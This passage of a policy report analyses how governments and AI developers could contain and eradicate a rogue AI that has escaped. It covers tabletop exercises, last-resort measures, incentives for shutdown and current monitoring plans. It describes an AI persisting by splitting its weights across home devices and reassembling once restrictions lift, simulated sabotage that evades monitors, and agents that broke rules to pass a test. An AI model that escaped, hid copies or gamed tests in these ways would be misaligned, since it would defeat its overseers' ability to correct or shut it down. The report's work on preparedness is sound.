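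In all four runs, participants wanted to switch off infected systems but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were in use across the country or which were most vulnerable. They would have needed help from the companies, some of them foreign, that made and ran the systems. For a list of infrastructure to unplug, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also couldn't estimate how much harm their own emergency measures would do.

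After learning that the attacker was an AI, participants in every run wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. In one run, participants pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would need to organise a response. In two runs, participants discussed what to tell the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, but others feared people would wreck equipment the country needed.

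The participants were willing to act, which counts against the claim that nobody would respond, but they lacked information, legal and technical means, and a plan. The exercise made the decision easier than it might be in reality, because participants had 26 deaths to respond to and were told for certain in the second half that an AI was responsible. If a rogue AI quietly committed fraud to fund itself, officials would have neither deaths to respond to nor certainty that an AI was responsible. In another way, the exercise was harder than reality might be, because the AI had already spread around the world and it was too late to contain it easily.

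Doubt about the evidence would probably slow real officials more. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise closer to this problem, in which participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5 to help officials judge such evidence. At level 1, researchers have seen warning signs only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 involves widespread incidents in ordinary use, concealment and measurable harm, and at level 5 the controls have failed. The attack on Hugging Face is hard to place because it came out of a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but harmed another company, which suggests a higher level. Officials who disagreed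 about the level would probably also disagree about what to do.

### Measures of last resort

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread worldwide and threatened humanity or the government's survival.

| Measure | What it would take | Why the AI might survive |
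|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space | About 150 explosions to hit a tenth of the world's land hard | Buildings shield the machines inside them |
| Withdrawing the routes that carry internet traffic | Control of nearly all the biggest network companies, most of them probably outside the US | It could set up other routes through machines it controls |
| Shutting down the system that turns web names into numerical addresses | Control of the 12 organisations that run its central servers, nine of them based in the US | It could use the numerical addresses directly |
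| Disconnecting internet exchanges and undersea cables | Work at hundreds of sites around the world | Private links and satellites would still carry traffic |
| An AI that hunts the rogue AI | A system able to break into the same machines | Tight human control might make the hunter too weak |

The nuclear option has the worst side effects. Each explosion would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. A metal-clad building without windows weakens the pulse tenfold, and Vermeer suspects that large computing facilities are especially well shielded. The attack could therefore spare many of the AI's machines while wrecking the power grid that people depend on, though losing power would hurt the AI too. The explosions would also look like a first strike to other nuclear states, which might retaliate.

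An internet shutdown is less destructive but unlikely to be complete. There are more than 1,000 exchanges, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. That would slow an AI's spread, but it wouldn't remove any copies, and people would have to organise their removal without the internet.

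Vermeer thinks AI tools are relatively more likely to work, though still highly speculative. An AI built to hunt the rogue one would have a big advantage, because its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to scrounge for hardware. But if people loosened their control so that the hunter could compete, they might end up with two rogue AIs. He also considers "digital vermin", programs that would spread to the same machines as the rogue AI and use up their computing power, though a capable AI might delete them.

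This pessimism applies to a narrow set of measures. Vermeer deliberately left out local ones, such as cutting power to a data centre or isolating part of a network, and anything that requires long negotiation with other countries. He concludes that planning with partners beforehand would allow many quick local, regional and national responses, which could work better than one country taking drastic action alone. His paper therefore shows that a late response by one country would probably fail, but it doesn't show the same for an early, joint response.

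For an AI that lives on fraud, the drastic measures hardly matter, because no government would set off nuclear weapons to stop fraud. What matters is whether companies would close accounts and switch off rented machines. (The agreement among these three works is also weaker evidence than it looks. Vermeer helped write the report on the RAND exercise, and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper and builds on his research.)

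### Eradicating the AI before lifting the shutdown

Gruetzemacher warns that if people relax containment before they have eradicated the AI, the danger returns at nearly its original size. How much of it returns depends on what containment did to the copies. If a government only cut network connections, every copy could resume work when the connections came back. If hosting companies deleted most of the copies, the AI would have to rebuild from the few that remained. At the growth and removal rates used earlier, a single remaining copy would probably fail to rebuild.

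A hostile AI might prepare for this. In Gruetzemacher's example, the AI splits its weights among many people's home devices and leaves behind a small program that watches the news. When reports suggest that the authorities are lifting their restrictions, the program puts the AI back together. It might run very slowly, as he admits, but it would have learned from its first attempt. (So would the defenders, who would now know which model to look for.)

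Storing the weights this way is easier than it sounds, but it requires spare copies. If the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B were split into 1,000 pieces, each piece would be about 119 megabytes, small enough to fit on a phone. But if each piece has an independent 1% chance of disappearing, the chance that all 1,000 survive is only about 0.004%. With three copies of every piece, that chance rises to 99.9%.

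Police faced a milder version of this problem with Emotet. It came back because someone still had the code, but police could leave the infected computers running in the meantime. During a Class 1 shutdown, hosting companies would lose money every day, and whichever reopened first could take its rivals' customers. An AI that stayed quiet would strengthen the case for reopening, since nobody could easily prove it was still there.

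Gruetzemacher describes two ways governments could be nearly certain that a rogue AI is no longer a threat. They could leave some restrictions in place indefinitely, or they could replace the network and computing equipment. He thinks they are unlikely to replace the equipment unless the damage is already close to threatening human survival. He also accepts that recovery can begin while a contained AI still exists, though it would be much harder.

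### Who would want a shutdown

A rogue AI would probably frighten governments more than fraud does. Scam centres have taken billions from Americans without the US government considering electromagnetic weapons against them, while RAND's participants raised that idea within two hours. But the participants were reacting to deaths and captured factories. If an AI only committed fraud, officials might treat it as ordinary fraud. Its obscurity would then protect it, much as it protects small scam crews, unless people realised what it was.

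A shutdown is also easier to coordinate because large models need expensive hardware, so fewer companies can host them than can host a scam website. Full compliance is more likely when fewer companies have to comply. A government order could make compliance more uniform, but only among companies within that government's jurisdiction. In case C, this advantage largely disappears because small models can run on many people's machines.

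A developer that catches its model trying to escape may be less willing to act than it would seem. *Catching AIs red-handed*, a 2024 essay from Redwood Research, describes one option as "catch-then-shut-down", in which the developer stops using the model. The essay treats this as plausible but warns that many people with a stake in the model would be deeply opposed. Customers, for instance, may have contracts that penalise the developer if the model is unavailable. The essay therefore recommends that developers commit in advance to shutting the model down and write exceptions into those contracts.

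Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, sounded more doubtful in an early 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He was discussing models that a company suspects of scheming but has not caught in the act. He thought a company might keep using such a model because its competitors were more careless, countries had failed to coordinate, or other AIs had already escaped.

A rogue AI's escape could make a shutdown more urgent but developers less willing to take part in it. A developer may feel that it needs its own best model to defend itself, even if that model is the one that escaped. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* raises the related question of whether people could defeat a rogue superintelligence only by racing to hand power to other AIs.

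The events of 2026 partly fit these predictions. OpenAI locked away a research model that had no customers and kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, as expected if customers make a model harder to withdraw. It also used the incident to build a test for later models, which is closer to Redwood's alternative, where a developer learns from catching a model and carries on. But these events didn't fully test the argument. Redwood uses "caught" to mean that people have seen strong, direct evidence of a model working against its developer's safety measures. OpenAI's agents broke rules to pass a test, and the company's staff could believe that the missing safeguards explained why.

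Governments have competing interests too. Suppose an AI runs in two countries and survives unless both close their data centres. Each country would lose 1 unit by closing them and 5 units if the AI survived. A country does better by closing its data centres only if it thinks the other is more than 20% likely to do the same. If it would lose 4 units by closing them, that threshold rises to 80%. If the AI's survival would do less harm than the closure, as might be true of an AI that only commits fraud, the country should keep them open.

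A state could also gain by waiting. If the AI mostly harms a rival, the rival may weaken itself by shutting down its infrastructure while the other state's companies keep working. RAND's participants worried about this and asked for ways to deter states that might exploit the crisis. One country that refuses to act, or reopens too early, can undo what the others achieved by shutting down.

Redwood's essay suggests that clearly catching a rogue AI could make international cooperation more likely, because everyone could see the evidence. But the developer would have to share it, and a company that expects a government to seize its servers might say nothing, like the fictional hosting company in Ånestrand's scenario.

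### Plans and tested capacity in late 2026

Companies have the most developed shutdown plans. At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads the reasoning of other agents and alerts staff when one seems to be doing something dangerous. According to Axios, a new rule requires staff to then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The rule might not have stopped the agents in June, because staff could have declared that alert a false alarm. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without any human decision.

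Anthropic has put more effort into testing whether its monitors notice sabotage at all. Only eight of the 40 simulated attacks mentioned in the first section were caught every time. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. MuleSoft claims that the kill switch it sells blocks an agent's credentials and keeps working even if the agent tries to evade it.

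All of these work on systems that the company or its customer already controls, so they help mainly in case A. They can also keep case A from becoming case B. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends limiting where developers deploy an AI, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. These limits would leave fewer accounts and machines to search after an escape. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, urge governments to help protect model weights.

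In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested building AI chips that work only with a valid licence. An authority could then stop copies of a rogue AI on other people's machines by refusing to renew the chips' licences, even without knowing who was running the machines. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they need to be made harder to bypass. Countries with access to the chips would also have to agree to build the licence check into all of the most advanced ones, and chips already in use without it would keep working.

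Governments have started to require AI developers to report safety incidents. A California law passed in 2025 gave large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports help officials learn from incidents, but an AI that copies itself every hour could spread widely in 15 days. The duty to report also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so it doesn't help with an escape the developer hasn't noticed.

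Governments have also held rehearsals. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet to become familiar with AI risks. Like the American exercises, these sessions could reveal gaps in people's knowledge, but they did not test whether anyone could phone a hosting company at night and get a thousand machines switched off.

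Participants in the RAND exercise wanted a back channel to China, set up before a crisis so that officials on both sides would already be familiar with the threat. In September 2026 the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Officials could use it to settle whether the other country was behind an attack, the question that held up the exercise, much faster than investigators could. But a government that receives a warning would still have to believe it, find the machines on its own territory and order their owners to switch them off.
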